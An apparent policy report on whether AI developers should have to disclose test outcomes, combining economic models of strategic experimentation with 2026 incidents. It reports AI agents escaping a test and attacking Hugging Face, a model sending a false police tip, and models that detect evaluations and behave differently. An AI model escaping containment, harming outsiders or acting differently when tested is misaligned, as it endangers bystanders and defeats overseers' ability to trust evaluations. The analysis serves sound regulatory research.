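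Ball proposes that the government license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers who meet them. Certification would be voluntary, and it would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models. It would not protect the developer if a model escaped its systems and harmed outsiders. Ball wrote in April 2025 that if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online, "OpenAI could and likely should face tort liability for this". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. So even a plan designed to shield developers from lawsuits would leave them liable for this kind of accident.

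### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office presents the argument about external costs as a legal claim that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

The state's two main claims are that OpenAI broke a law against unfair business practices, partly by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares. California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money to people who lost it and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If a court counted each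 of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, but the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more.

Much of the dispute is about access to information. In early August, a group of 15 states led by Iowa publicly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, on 30 September. The state alleges that OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

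OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general, and that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The court has not yet ruled. But four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and the state says it still lacks a full list of the incidents. If OpenAI had been required to report test outcomes, California could have had that list before it began to investigate.

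### The case for relying on courts and reputation

According to Ball, some people think existing liability law is more effective and less burdensome than new regulation. Ball would let companies choose between the two. There are good arguments for this view. The largest AI companies can afford to pay for any accident their tests are known to have caused. They also sell to businesses that trust them with confidential data, so a reputation for losing control of agents could drive customers away. Without a court order, OpenAI commissioned an outside report on the July attack and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

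Regulation could also do harm. Ball warns that a central regulator would give professions and industries that compete with AI a place to lobby for delays, and that one bad court ruling could set American developers back by months. The risk of a bad ruling is also an argument against liability. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which a greater risk of lawsuits reduced innovation in medical implants, although some earlier research had suggested the opposite.

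Courts and reputation may well be enough for a case like Hugging Face, where the victim noticed the attack and the culprit came forward and can pay. They work less well if an agent copies data and nobody notices, or if the damage exceeds the company's assets. Customers can react only to what they hear about, and if California is right, OpenAI had told the public about roughly a third of its incidents. Reputational damage can even fall on the wrong company, because a developer that searches hard for incidents and publishes them all will look worse than one that doesn't check. The people at risk are also often not customers, and a business that is happy with its AI model may not care much that the same model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

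### What each instrument needs to know

Outcome disclosure could supply the information these instruments depend on, though it would not replace any of them. In the model of two-stage approval, everyone sees the test results before the regulator makes its second decision. If the developer could hide a bad result, the regulator would have to either approve a system blindly or risk blocking a safe one. Henry and colleagues also assume that research findings are public, and defend this by pointing out that drug companies must reveal the results of their clinical trials. The assumption is weaker for AI tests, given how much trouble California has had getting a list of incidents.

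A victim needs to know whom to sue, and a court that wants to adjust damages for undetected cases needs an estimate of how many there are. Insurers need to know how often tests go wrong, and reports of near misses are especially useful to them because serious losses are still rare. An insurer that had never paid a claim for an AI test could still learn from AISI's July test.

Developers would want something in return for disclosing this information, because a candid report can become evidence against them. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests a trade in which responsible developers become more transparent and face less liability.

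The instruments differ in who has to receive the test results. Approval requires disclosure only to the regulator, compensation to the victims, and insurance to the insurer. A developer could satisfy all three without telling its competitors anything. But reputation works only if the public finds out, including competitors.

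## Do developers test more when their results stay private?

Economic theory suggests that firms test less when competitors can learn from their results without running tests themselves. The main model of this problem is in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026). In it, two firms run at least as many risky tests when results are private as when they are public. With private results, they sometimes run twice as many as would be best for the firms themselves. The model covers risky trials in general, not AI specifically.

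### Two firms and an uncertain technology

In the model, two firms take turns choosing whether to test a new technology. The technology is either good for both firms or bad for both. Neither knows which at first, but both believe it is good with probability p₀. Each test costs c. If the technology is good, a test pays m with probability λ and otherwise pays nothing. If it is bad, a test never pays. Both firms value £1 received one round later at £δ today, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1 and a round is one turn for each firm.

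A single success proves that the technology is good. The successful firm then continues at every turn, because a good technology earns it g = λm − c per turn on average, and g is positive by assumption. Testing the technology and using it are therefore the same action in this model. Because a firm that has found a good technology never stops, the useful comparison is how many tests the firms run on a bad technology before they give up, which is what all the counts below show.

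A failed test makes a firm less confident but doesn't settle the question, since even a good technology sometimes fails. If the firm's belief was p before the test, a failure reduces it to

φ(p) = p(1 − λ) / [p(1 − λ) + 1 − p].

For example, suppose a test costs £1 million and a good technology pays £2.5 million with probability 0.8, so g is £1 million. Let p₀ be 1/3 and δ be 0.9. Out of 15 such technologies, 5 would be good and 10 bad. If a firm tested each once, 4 of the good ones would succeed, while the other good one and all 10 bad ones would fail. A technology that fails its first test therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of being good.

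The first test loses £333,000 on average in the short run. But it has a 4 in 15 chance of success, and a success would bring later profits worth £9 million today. Including those profits, the test is worth about £2.07 million to the firm. If it fails, a second test would lose about £164,000 on average even with later profits included, so a firm on its own would stop after one failed test.

The firm breaks even on one last test when its belief equals the cut-off

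p* = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ(1 − λ))].

A lone firm keeps testing only while its belief is above p*. In the example, it stops after one failure, because its belief is then about 0.091 and p* is about 0.109.

### Public results and free riding

Now suppose there are two firms and both see every result. Firm 1 tests and fails. Firm 2 sees the failure, so its belief also falls to 1 in 11, and it doesn't test. Together they have run one test, the same number a single firm would have run. Renault and colleagues show that, in general, two firms run the same total number of tests as one firm would when results are public. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own.

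For the two firms together, one test is too few. A second test would lose £164,000 on average for the firm that ran it but would be worth about £700,000 to the other firm, which could adopt the technology after a success without having risked anything. The firm deciding whether to test ignores this benefit. A single owner of both firms would count it and stop only at a lower cut-off, p**. The formula for p** is the same as for p*, with √δ in place of δ, because the owner has two turns in each round. In the example, p** is about 0.06. The owner would therefore run a second test and stop if that failed too, since the belief would then be only 1 in 51.

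Each firm would also prefer the other to run the first test. Firm 1 gains £2.07 million on average if it tests. If it waits and firm 2 tests instead, it gains £2.40 million, because it gets the same information slightly later and risks none of its own money. Waiting to learn from a rival's costly tests instead of running one's own is called free riding. The test still happens eventually, but it may be late. In one equilibrium, each firm tests only with a certain probability at each turn, hoping the other will go first.

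The problem arises even when the firms act at the same time instead of taking turns. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2012) models this case and shows that, when results are public, the firms together run at most one test more or fewer than a lone firm would.

### Why private results keep firms testing

Suppose instead that each firm can see whether the other is testing, but not how the test went. In the example, firm 1 tests and fails. Firm 2 knows only that firm 1 ran a test, which it expected anyway, so its belief is still 1/3.

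Firm 2 could wait and infer firm 1's result from what it does next, because a successful firm would carry on and an unsuccessful one would stop. Waiting is worth £2.40 million on average, but testing right away is worth £2.55 million, because the test might pay off immediately and might succeed where firm 1 was unlucky. Firm 2 therefore tests. If its test fails too, both firms stop.

The firms therefore run two tests when results are private and one when they are public. An earlier version of the paper, Renault, Solan and Vieille's *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), gives the condition for these plans to be an equilibrium, which is that p₀ lies between about 0.291 and 0.345, given the other numbers in the example. A single owner would also choose two tests. Secrecy helps the pair here because it keeps firm 2 from learning the one fact that would have deterred it from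 testing.

When firms test repeatedly, secrecy can also prolong testing. Suppose firm 1 tests turn after turn. It may have succeeded and be collecting its profits, or it may have failed every time and still be hopeful. Firm 2 can't tell which, so it gives some weight to success. That makes it more optimistic than if it had seen firm 1's failures, and it keeps testing for longer. Renault and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that, in every Nash equilibrium, firms with private results run at least as many tests as firms with public ones.

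Firm 1 may be able to exploit firm 2's uncertainty. If it tests again after a failure, firm 2 may conclude that it has succeeded and decide to run another test too. If firm 2's test works, firm 2 will carry on testing, and firm 1 will learn from this that the technology is good. Firm 1 has then paid for one test and learned from two. This is the encouragement effect, and it makes a firm willing to test at a lower belief than it otherwise would. The belief at which a test of this kind breaks even is

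p̂ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

In the example, p̂ is about 0.095, slightly below p*. A firm that put the chance of a good technology at 10% would lose £80,000 on average from a test that had no effect on its rival. If it led the rival to run one more test, the firm would instead gain about £50,000.

Firm 2 knows that firm 1 has this incentive and allows for it when interpreting firm 1's behaviour. It also knows that no firm would abandon a technology it had found profitable, so as soon as firm 1 stops testing, firm 2 can infer that all of firm 1's tests failed. Renault and colleagues call beliefs that follow this rule "reasonable". A firm can therefore bluff successfully only while it keeps paying for tests.

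In the example, bluffing isn't worthwhile. After each firm has run one test, firm 1 could run another to mislead firm 2, but it would lose about £20,000 on average. Stopping is worth about £650,000 to firm 1, because it will learn from firm 2's next move whether firm 2's test succeeded.

The firms can't encourage each other forever. If both kept testing regardless of their results, neither would learn anything from seeing the other test. Each would know only about its own failures, and as these accumulated, it would eventually give up.

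### How many extra tests

Renault and colleagues also compare the number of tests with the joint optimum, N**, which is the number that a single owner of both firms would choose. Firms with private results run at least N** − 2 tests and at most 2N**. This holds for equilibria in which the firms have reasonable beliefs and don't randomise, provided the technology looks promising enough at first for a lone firm to test it.

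The upper limit is twice N** because each firm runs at most N** tests. No firm tests when its belief is below p̂, unless it is convinced that its rival has succeeded, and p̂ is always higher than p**, the single owner's cut-off. After N** failures of its own, a firm's belief is below p**, and so below p̂, even if it has learned nothing from its rival. The lower limit holds because testing continues at least until the two firms' combined failures would bring the belief down to p̂, which takes at most two fewer failures than bringing it down to p**.

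Firms can reach the upper limit if they are confident and impatient. Suppose the costs and payments are the same as in the first example, but p₀ is 0.88 and δ is 0.5, which might describe firms whose tests are years apart. One failure lowers the belief to 0.59 and a second lowers it to 0.23. With public results, the firms stop after two tests, since p* is 0.36. Two tests is also the joint optimum, since p** is 0.25. With private results, each firm sees only its own failures and gives up after two, so the firms run four tests in total.

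| Example | Tests with public results | Tests with private results | Joint optimum for the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ = 1/3, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p₀ = 0.88, δ = 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the first example, secrecy makes up for a shortage of tests. In the second, there is no shortage, and secrecy leads to two extra tests that neither firm would have run if it had known about the other's failures. Whether secrecy benefits even the firms depends on how confident and patient they are, which a regulator would find hard to measure.

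The possible excess also grows with the number of firms. With five firms, the upper limit would be five times the joint optimum. These limits cover equilibria in which firms don't randomise, but such equilibria don't always exist, and they are often missing when firms are very patient. Renault and colleagues describe one such case, in which the firms randomise and run one, two or three tests, while the joint optimum is two and firms with public results would run one. Secrecy still never reduces testing in these cases, but the limits of N** − 2 and 2N** may not hold.

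Firms might also do better by keeping results private for a while and then sharing them. Heidhues and colleagues let the firms send each other messages at no cost. If the firms are optimistic enough at the start, each can run as many tests as a single owner of both firms would want, and only then tell the other whether it succeeded. Neither firm gains by falsely announcing a success, because the other would go on using the technology without reporting its results, and the liar would learn nothing more from it. This suggests that a disclosure rule could reduce free riding by giving developers time to finish a series of tests before their rivals see the results.

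### Hidden dead ends

Competitors often lose when a rival succeeds, which gives them another reason for secrecy. The models so far leave out this loss. Akcigit and Liu (2011), in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation*, study two firms that compete for prizes only one of them can win. Both start on a risky research project that may be a dead end, and they can switch to a safer project that pays less. Neither firm can see what the other is working on, and only successes become public, for example through patents.

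A firm that discovers a dead end moves to the safe project without telling anyone. If it warned its rival, the rival would move too and compete for the smaller prize. So the rival continues research that the first firm already knows is useless.

Secrecy can also cause the opposite mistake, where a firm gives up on a project that would have worked. As time passes without a patent from the stronger firm, the weaker one starts to suspect that its rival has hit a dead end and quietly dropped the project.

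Akcigit and Liu simulate two competing firms using rough figures from the drug industry. The firms together spend an average of 14.9 years of research on risky projects for each successful drug when they keep their results secret, compared with 11 years when they share them. The cost per drug is $499 million instead of $382 million. With secrecy, the firms lose about 12% to 13% of the value they could have earned together, almost all of it because they repeat each other's dead ends. The loss is still about 12% when the safe project would earn only $1 more than it costs, because a firm with any profit to protect has no reason to warn its rival. These figures come from a simple model, so they only show how large the effect could be.

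Repeating a known dead end is worse than the extra test in the first example, because it can't succeed, while firm 2's test in that example might have. If the tests are dangerous, bystanders also face the same risk again for nothing. This model has no free riding, since a rival's success only takes a prize away. Sharing results would therefore be best for the two firms as a pair, although neither wants to go first.

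Akcigit and Liu propose paying firms to report their failures. Two competing firms would leave deposits with a neutral mediator, and a firm that could prove it had found a dead end would be paid from its rival's deposit. The payment would have to be large enough to make up for the extra competition the firm would then face on the safe project. They admit that their exact scheme isn't practical, because the right payments depend on details of the model. But the principle could apply to AI, where a developer now has little to gain from telling its competitors that an approach has failed.

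### How well the theory fits AI tests

The encouragement effect requires firms to see each other's tests. This is realistic for self-driving cars, which rivals can watch on the street, but less realistic for AI agents. Other developers could not watch OpenAI's July test as it ran, so it could not have encouraged them. The hidden research projects in Akcigit and Liu's model more closely resemble such tests, and the main effect of secrecy in that model is that firms duplicate each other's research.

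The two-firm model also leaves out competition to be first, which can reverse the result. *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2023) models two scientists whose experiments may produce nothing, a modest finding or a breakthrough. The first to publish takes all the credit. A scientist with a modest finding must choose whether to publish it or keep looking for something better. She may publish immediately if results are private, for fear that her rival has a similar finding. If results are public and she sees that her rival has nothing to publish yet, she may keep experimenting.

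Hoppe-Wewetzer and colleagues find that public results can lead to more experiments when breakthroughs are rare and may not be possible, and experiments often produce nothing. Private results can lead to more experiments when a breakthrough is probably possible and experiments usually produce something. A developer that rushes out an adequate product for fear of being beaten is much like the scientist with a modest finding, so disclosure might lead to more testing before release in a close race.

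Free riding also depends on a firm being able to stop testing and resume once a rival has found the answer. *On games of strategic experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille 2013) studies firms that choose only when to stop for good, and finds that they earn more when results are public. AI developers can usually pause a line of testing and resume it later, so free riding is probably a concern for them. It would be less of a concern for a company that had to close its test programme and dismiss its drivers to wait.

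Other simplifications probably matter less. Renault and colleagues say their main conclusions would hold with more than two firms, or with firms that don't take turns.

A more serious gap in their model is that a test shows only whether a technology is profitable. The technology's quality is fixed, so nobody can use a failure to improve it. But developers often test AI systems to find and fix faults, and a rival can use a published fault to make its own tests safer. Anthropic, for example, stopped its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's July disclosure because it had found a similar problem in its own records, not because it was free riding.

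The cost c also covers only what the firm itself pays for a test. The model includes only the two firms, so "too few" tests means fewer than would maximize their combined profit. If each test also puts bystanders at risk, the best number for society is lower than this profit-maximizing number, and may be no higher than the number firms would run if results were public.

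## How high must the cost to bystanders be before disclosure improves welfare?

In the two-firm example from the previous section, disclosure gives higher welfare than secrecy once each test does more than about £312,000 of harm to bystanders on average, or 31% of the £1 million the firm spends on the test. This threshold comes from adding harm to bystanders to the example and recalculating welfare. It is not a result from Renault and colleagues, whose model has no bystanders.

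### Adding bystanders to the example

The technology in the example has a one in three chance of being good, and a first test has a 4 in 15 chance of success. A good technology earns a firm £1 million per round on average. Each round of delay reduces the value of those earnings by 10%, so they are worth £10 million today if they start this round, £9 million if they start next round, and £8.1 million if they start the round after.

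A test is exploratory if the firm running it doesn't yet know that the technology works. Let h be the average harm, in millions of pounds, that an exploratory test does to bystanders. The firms don't pay for this harm, so they still run one exploratory test when results are public and two when results are private.

With public results, firm 1 tests immediately. The test costs £1 million and earns £667,000 on average, so it loses a third of a million. If it succeeds, firm 1 uses the technology from the next round. Firm 2 has its turn later in the same round and can start straight away. The two firms' joint profit is

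−1/3 + 4/15 × (9 + 10) = 4.73.

With private results, both firms test in the first round and lose two thirds of a million between them. A firm that succeeds uses the technology from the second round. A firm that fails can still benefit if the other succeeded, because it will see the other carry on. Firm 2 sees this in time to use the technology in the second round. Firm 1 moves before firm 2, so it has to wait until the third. A good technology fails a test 20% of the time, which makes the joint profit

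−2/3 + 4/15 × (9 + 0.2 × 8.1) + 4/15 × (9 + 0.2 × 9) = 5.05.

Subtracting the harm to bystanders gives welfare of 4.733 − h with disclosure and 5.045 − 2h with secrecy. The firms earn £312,000 more with secrecy, but bystanders are exposed to one more test. Disclosure is therefore better when h is above 0.312. For a crash that would do £40 million of harm, as in the road trial described earlier, this threshold corresponds to a crash probability of about 1 in 128 per test.

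### How many tests would be best?

A planner who saw every result and cared about everyone would sometimes want a number of tests that neither rule produces. After one failure, the technology has a 1 in 11 chance of being good. A second test would then be worth

2/11 − 1 + (0.8/11) × (9 + 9) = 0.49

to the two firms together. The planner would run it only if h was below 0.49. The first test is worth 4.73 to the firms, so the planner would run no tests at all if h was above that.

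| Average harm per test | Better of the two rules | What the planner would do |
|---|---|---|
| Below £0.31 million | Secrecy | Test once, and again if the first test fails |
| £0.31 million to £0.49 million | Disclosure | Test once, and again if the first test fails |
| £0.49 million to £4.73 million | Disclosure | Test once |
| Above £4.73 million | Disclosure, but no testing is better still | Not test |

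When the cost to bystanders is between £0.31 million and £0.49 million, disclosure leads to too few tests but is still better than secrecy. The planner would run a second test only after a failure. Under secrecy, firm 2 runs an exploratory test even when firm 1 has already succeeded, which exposes bystanders to a risk that sharing firm 1's result could have prevented. Secrecy also delays the benefit when firm 2 is the one that succeeds, because firm 1 takes a round to find out.

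When the harm to bystanders, h, is between £0.49 million and £4.73 million, disclosure alone leads the firms to run exactly as many tests as the planner would, so the government doesn't need to set a limit. It doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm either, because the top of this range is almost ten times the bottom. If h is £1 million, for example, welfare is £3.73 million with disclosure and £3.05 million with secrecy.

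If h is above £4.73 million, disclosure is too weak, because the single test that still goes ahead reduces welfare. At £6 million, the loss is £1.27 million. Secrecy would be much worse, with a loss of £6.95 million, but both firms would still make money. The government would have to stop the test directly, for instance by requiring prior approval.

### What moves the thresholds

The first threshold is the extra profit from secrecy divided by the number of extra tests. The figures above assume that firm 1 tests immediately when results are public. But in the equilibrium where both firms hesitate, each has only a 38% chance of testing at each turn. The joint profit with disclosure then falls to about £4.36 million, and disclosure is better than secrecy only if the harm per test is above about £645,000. A regulator that expects developers to wait for each other should therefore demand stronger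 evidence of harm before it requires disclosure.

The calculation also leaves out people who use the technology after the tests. Secrecy makes the firms more likely to discover a good technology, which adds about 0.65 turns of use on average, after discounting. This extra use strengthens the case for secrecy if users gain more from each turn than they pay, but weakens it if the released product harms bystanders. The table shows both effects in millions of pounds.

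| | Disclosure beats secrecy above | A second test is not worthwhile above | No test is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.31 | 0.49 | 4.73 |
| Users gain an extra 0.5 per turn | 0.63 | 1.15 | 7.27 |
| The product does 0.2 of harm per turn | 0.18 | 0.23 | 3.72 |

A technology that would be very useful to the public therefore justifies more risk in testing. This argument for secrecy is stronger for a medical AI system whose maker captures little of the benefit, for example, than for a product whose maker can charge users nearly all it is worth to them.

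Sometimes disclosure is better even if the tests harm nobody. In the previous section's second example, confident, impatient firms ran two tests when results were public and four when they were private. Their joint profit is about £3.21 million with disclosure and £3.15 million with secrecy. The extra tests reduce the firms' joint profit, so any harm to bystanders strengthens the case for disclosure.

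All these figures depend on invented costs and probabilities, so none of them should go into a regulation. They do show what a regulator would need to find out, mainly how much the extra tests would harm bystanders compared with what developers and their customers would learn from them.

### When disclosure helps

The argument for disclosure assumes that developers don't already pay for the harm. With private results, firm 2 gains only £147,000 more from testing right away than from waiting to see what firm 1 does. If it had to pay bystanders more than that for each test, it would wait. Bystanders would then face one test whether or not disclosure was required, and disclosure would only spread the result faster.

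*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about harm to consumers. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was not careless, it doesn't matter whether the law requires firms to disclose risks. Liability for AI tests is far from this ideal because victims often can't tell who harmed them.

The developers also need to be exploring the same question. Firm 2 abandons its test because firm 1's failure lowers the chance of a good technology to 9%, below the cut-off of about 11%. If there were a one in ten chance that the firms' systems were too different for firm 1's result to be relevant to firm 2, then firm 2 would still have a 12% chance of success in the long run after the failure, and it would test anyway. Firm 1 would have given up a secret without making bystanders any safer. Two companies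 testing similar driving software in the same city probably meet this condition, but a company testing a car and another testing a coding agent do not.

For disclosure to improve welfare, the result must also be informative. If a good technology succeeded only 40% of the time, but brought twice the benefit when it did, one public failure would still leave a 23% chance that it was good, which would be enough to justify a second test. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between the evaluator and a possibly misaligned model, and says that in a well-designed evaluation the model cannot tell the test from real use. If it can, a good result is weak evidence of how the model will behave after release, and a rival that relied on it could skip a test it needed.

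Someone must also be able to verify the results. In the two-firm model, a firm can pretend to have succeeded only by paying for another test, but a written report is easy to falsify. A firm whose test had failed could report a success, wait for its rival to try the technology, and learn from the rival's honest report. Bystanders would then face the second test that disclosure was supposed to prevent. Logs that an inspector can check make this lie harder.

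The last condition is that the tests developers give up would not have prevented greater harm later. Suppose the second test had a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cause a £100 million accident after release. The test would then be worth an extra £1 million to society, and the threshold would rise from £0.31 million to £1.31 million. This is probably the hardest condition to check, because nobody can observe what a cancelled test would have found. It matters most for tests designed to find dangers, since a test that only measures whether customers like a product is unlikely to prevent a disaster.

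### Publishing failures in a race to launch

A company that knows more about its rivals' failures may also release its own product sooner. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) shows that this can make society worse off. In its model, two firms are working on the same product, which is either good or bad. Only the first to launch earns anything, and only if the product is good. Before launching, each firm looks for faults at no cost and without harming anyone. It will eventually find one if the product is bad, but never if the product is good.

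If results are private, a firm that sees its rival holding back can't tell whether the rival is still looking for faults or has found one and given up. Being first to launch is therefore a bad sign, because the rival may have found a fault that the firm missed. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize. This worry makes firms look for faults for longer before they launch. Publishing negative results removes the worry, so firms launch earlier.

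For example, suppose there is an even chance that the product is good, launching it costs 80% of what a good product would earn, and each of two firms takes a year on average to find a fault in a bad one. If the firms publish negative results, both are ready to launch after about eight months without finding a fault. If they don't, neither launches for almost 17 months. With four firms, the wait falls to about four months with disclosure but stays at almost 17 months without it.

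In this model, disclosure makes firms launch sooner but doesn't put more bad products on the market. Competition makes firms launch as soon as they expect to break even, which in the example is when they are 80% sure that the product is good. With disclosure, they learn from each other and reach 80% sooner. A bad product has a 25% chance of reaching the market with or without disclosure. The earlier launch is a loss only if the average launch does more harm than good, which in the example happens if a bad product harms outsiders more than four times as much as a good one benefits them.

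In that situation, secrecy only postpones a harm that the government should try to prevent. Requiring firms to be surer before they launch would do more good. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that governments deal with winner-takes-all competition first. Disclosure can be the better rule if the second firm to launch also earns a reasonable profit. Paying firms to publish their failures doesn't help in the race, because the fear of losing still determines when they launch.

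This is a serious warning for AI, where a few developers compete closely and release models quickly. But it is about the results of safe laboratory tests. When a test endangers bystanders before launch, the benefit of not repeating it has to be weighed against the risk of an earlier launch.

### Tests that a company runs only in private

A company may also be less willing to look for problems if the regulator sees every result. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product, which the company can test for free until a deadline. Both want to withdraw the product if it is certainly unsafe, but the company would tolerate more doubt about its safety than the regulator would.

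Suppose there is an 80% chance that the product is safe. The regulator will keep it on the market if that chance is at least 70%, and the company would do so if it were at least 50%. A full programme of tests has a 39% chance of exposing an unsafe product and a 78% chance of proving that a safe one is safe. If the tests prove nothing, confidence that the product is safe gradually falls to about 60% by the deadline.

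If the regulator can see the tests, the company stops testing just over halfway through, when confidence has fallen to 70%. More testing might reveal a fault the company would want to know about, but it would more likely raise enough doubt for the regulator to withdraw a product the company still wants to sell. If the tests are hidden, the company can continue without that risk. It reports any proof of danger and otherwise says nothing. The regulator knows this and still keeps the product on the market, because the company's silence means that a full search found no proof of danger.

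Out of 1,000 such products, 200 would be unsafe. Hidden testing would expose about 79 of them and observed testing only about 47. Both the company and the regulator are better off with hidden testing.

This result depends on a large disagreement between the company and the regulator. If the company wanted to be 55% sure instead of 50%, it would run the full programme even with the regulator watching. Secrecy would then only help it hide doubts that the regulator would have acted on. Secrecy also doesn't help if the regulator is initially inclined to withdraw the product, or if the company would sell it even with proof that it was unsafe.

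Polinsky and Shavell describe a related effect, in which firms that aren't liable for harm gather more information about risks if they may keep bad results secret. That extra information can be worth more than compulsory disclosure, under which firms would gather less.

In Herresthal's model, the regulator can do better than full secrecy or full transparency by inspecting the results at random, just rarely enough that the company keeps testing. In the example, the best inspection rate is about 55%. At that rate, the company still completes the programme, and the regulator sees the full evidence in more than half of cases. Spot checks of test logs would work similarly, although a real regulator couldn't calculate the best rate so precisely.

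The tests in this model cost nothing and put nobody at risk, so more testing is always good. A company that could hide tests on public roads or the live internet might also run more of them, but each would put bystanders at risk. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for laboratory tests and studies of a product that is already in use.

### When an uneventful test is good news

Disclosure can lead to more testing if the public learns about tests in which nothing went wrong. In the two-firm example, a test without a success discourages the other firm, whereas a day of driving without an accident encourages other firms to test. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, study technologies of the second kind, which only an accident can prove dangerous. In their model, everyone hears about every accident, but firms may or may not be able to see how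 much their rivals are testing.

If testing is hidden, a firm that sees a month without an accident can't easily tell whether its rivals tested a lot safely or didn't test. Each firm has a reason to wait while others take the risk, and it chooses its starting date partly at random so that the others can't plan around it. If testing is visible, rivals become more confident when a firm tests without an accident, and they test more too. The firms learn faster and are better off on average.

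Suppose a dangerous technology causes one accident a year, and each accident costs the firm five times what the technology saves it in a year. The firm discounts the future at 10% a year. A firm on its own would try the technology if the chance that it was dangerous was below 73%. Two firms that can't see each other's testing have the same limit. If they can see it, the limit rises to 76%, while the best limit for the pair would be 84%. Visibility makes firms only slightly more willing to start in this example, but Bonatti and Hörner prove that it always makes them more willing when news comes from accidents. When news comes from successes, visible testing discourages rivals instead.

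A regulator must therefore decide whether to publish only accidents or also the amount of testing, such as miles driven or hours of internet access. Publishing the amount makes the accident figures easier to interpret, but it can encourage rivals to test more. The extra testing is good for the firms in the model, which bear all the harm from their own accidents. Bystanders would face more tests in the short run, but they would benefit if the firms learned sooner that a technology was dangerous and stopped using it.

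### Bad news first, good news later

A disclosure rule can treat good and bad results differently. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) considers a large population deciding when to adopt a new technology, such as a vaccine. Early adopters produce evidence for everyone else, so each person is tempted to wait. An authority wants to maximise the adopters' welfare and can choose when to release the evidence, but it can't invent any.

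The authority's best policy is to publish bad news immediately and hold back good news until a fixed date. Bad news keeps people from adopting something harmful, whereas good news, while most people are still willing to adopt, changes only when they do it. Delaying the good news gives them less reason to wait, so more of them adopt early, which reveals any serious fault sooner. Compared with full transparency, nobody is worse off, and the more patient people, who adopt later, are better off. Knoepfle and Salmi point out that rules for medical trials already require prompt reports of serious side effects.

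For AI tests, this suggests that developers should publish accidents and near misses immediately but be allowed to keep their successes private for a time. Rivals would get the warnings they needed without being able to copy successful results right away. The delay would reduce free riding and address some of the developers' worries about trade secrets.

But the authority in this model doesn't count harm to bystanders. The best policy can lead to more early adoption than would be ideal for the adopters themselves, because more early adoption can bring out the good news sooner. If each early adopter also put others at risk, the authority would have to weigh that harm against the faster learning.

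The delay also works only if rivals can't infer the result from silence. In the two-firm example, every test either succeeds or fails. If firm 1 had to report a failure immediately but could delay reporting a success, firm 2 would know that no report meant success and would start using the technology straight away, so firm 1 would gain nothing from the delay. Many AI tests end without a clear answer, which makes silence harder to interpret. Such a delay would protect developers' secrets best in those cases, and least where rivals know that a test has finished and must have either worked or failed.

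## What has compulsory disclosure done in other industries?

Compulsory disclosure has made some workplaces safer and some rivers cleaner, but it may also have slowed the testing of new drugs. The clearest reductions in harm came where people outside the company could check the facts and put pressure on it. The evidence of slower innovation is newer and less certain.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

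The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects only a tiny share of workplaces each year. In 2009 it began sending local newspapers and trade magazines a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It didn't announce these cut-offs. Where the cut-off was $40,000, a company fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine led to a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

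*Regulation by shaming* (Johnson, American Economic Association, 2020) found that after the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a press release about a workplace's fine, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Injuries also fell. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same site by 48%, a smaller effect than news of a neighbour's fine. Press releases are cheap, and Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), gave a cautious figure of at least 40, so the exact number depends on the method.

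Workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Employers seem to have feared what their workers would do with the news more than the embarrassment. OSHA's own inspectors had found the violations, so the study shows what happens when a government publicises facts it has checked. It is weaker evidence about rules that require companies to report on themselves.

### Fracking and water pollution

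Fracking companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas, and the wells bring up large amounts of salty wastewater. From 2010, American states began requiring a public form for each new well, giving its location, its operator and the chemicals used. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) uses 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams in 16 states to compare changes in areas with fracking to changes in nearby areas without it.

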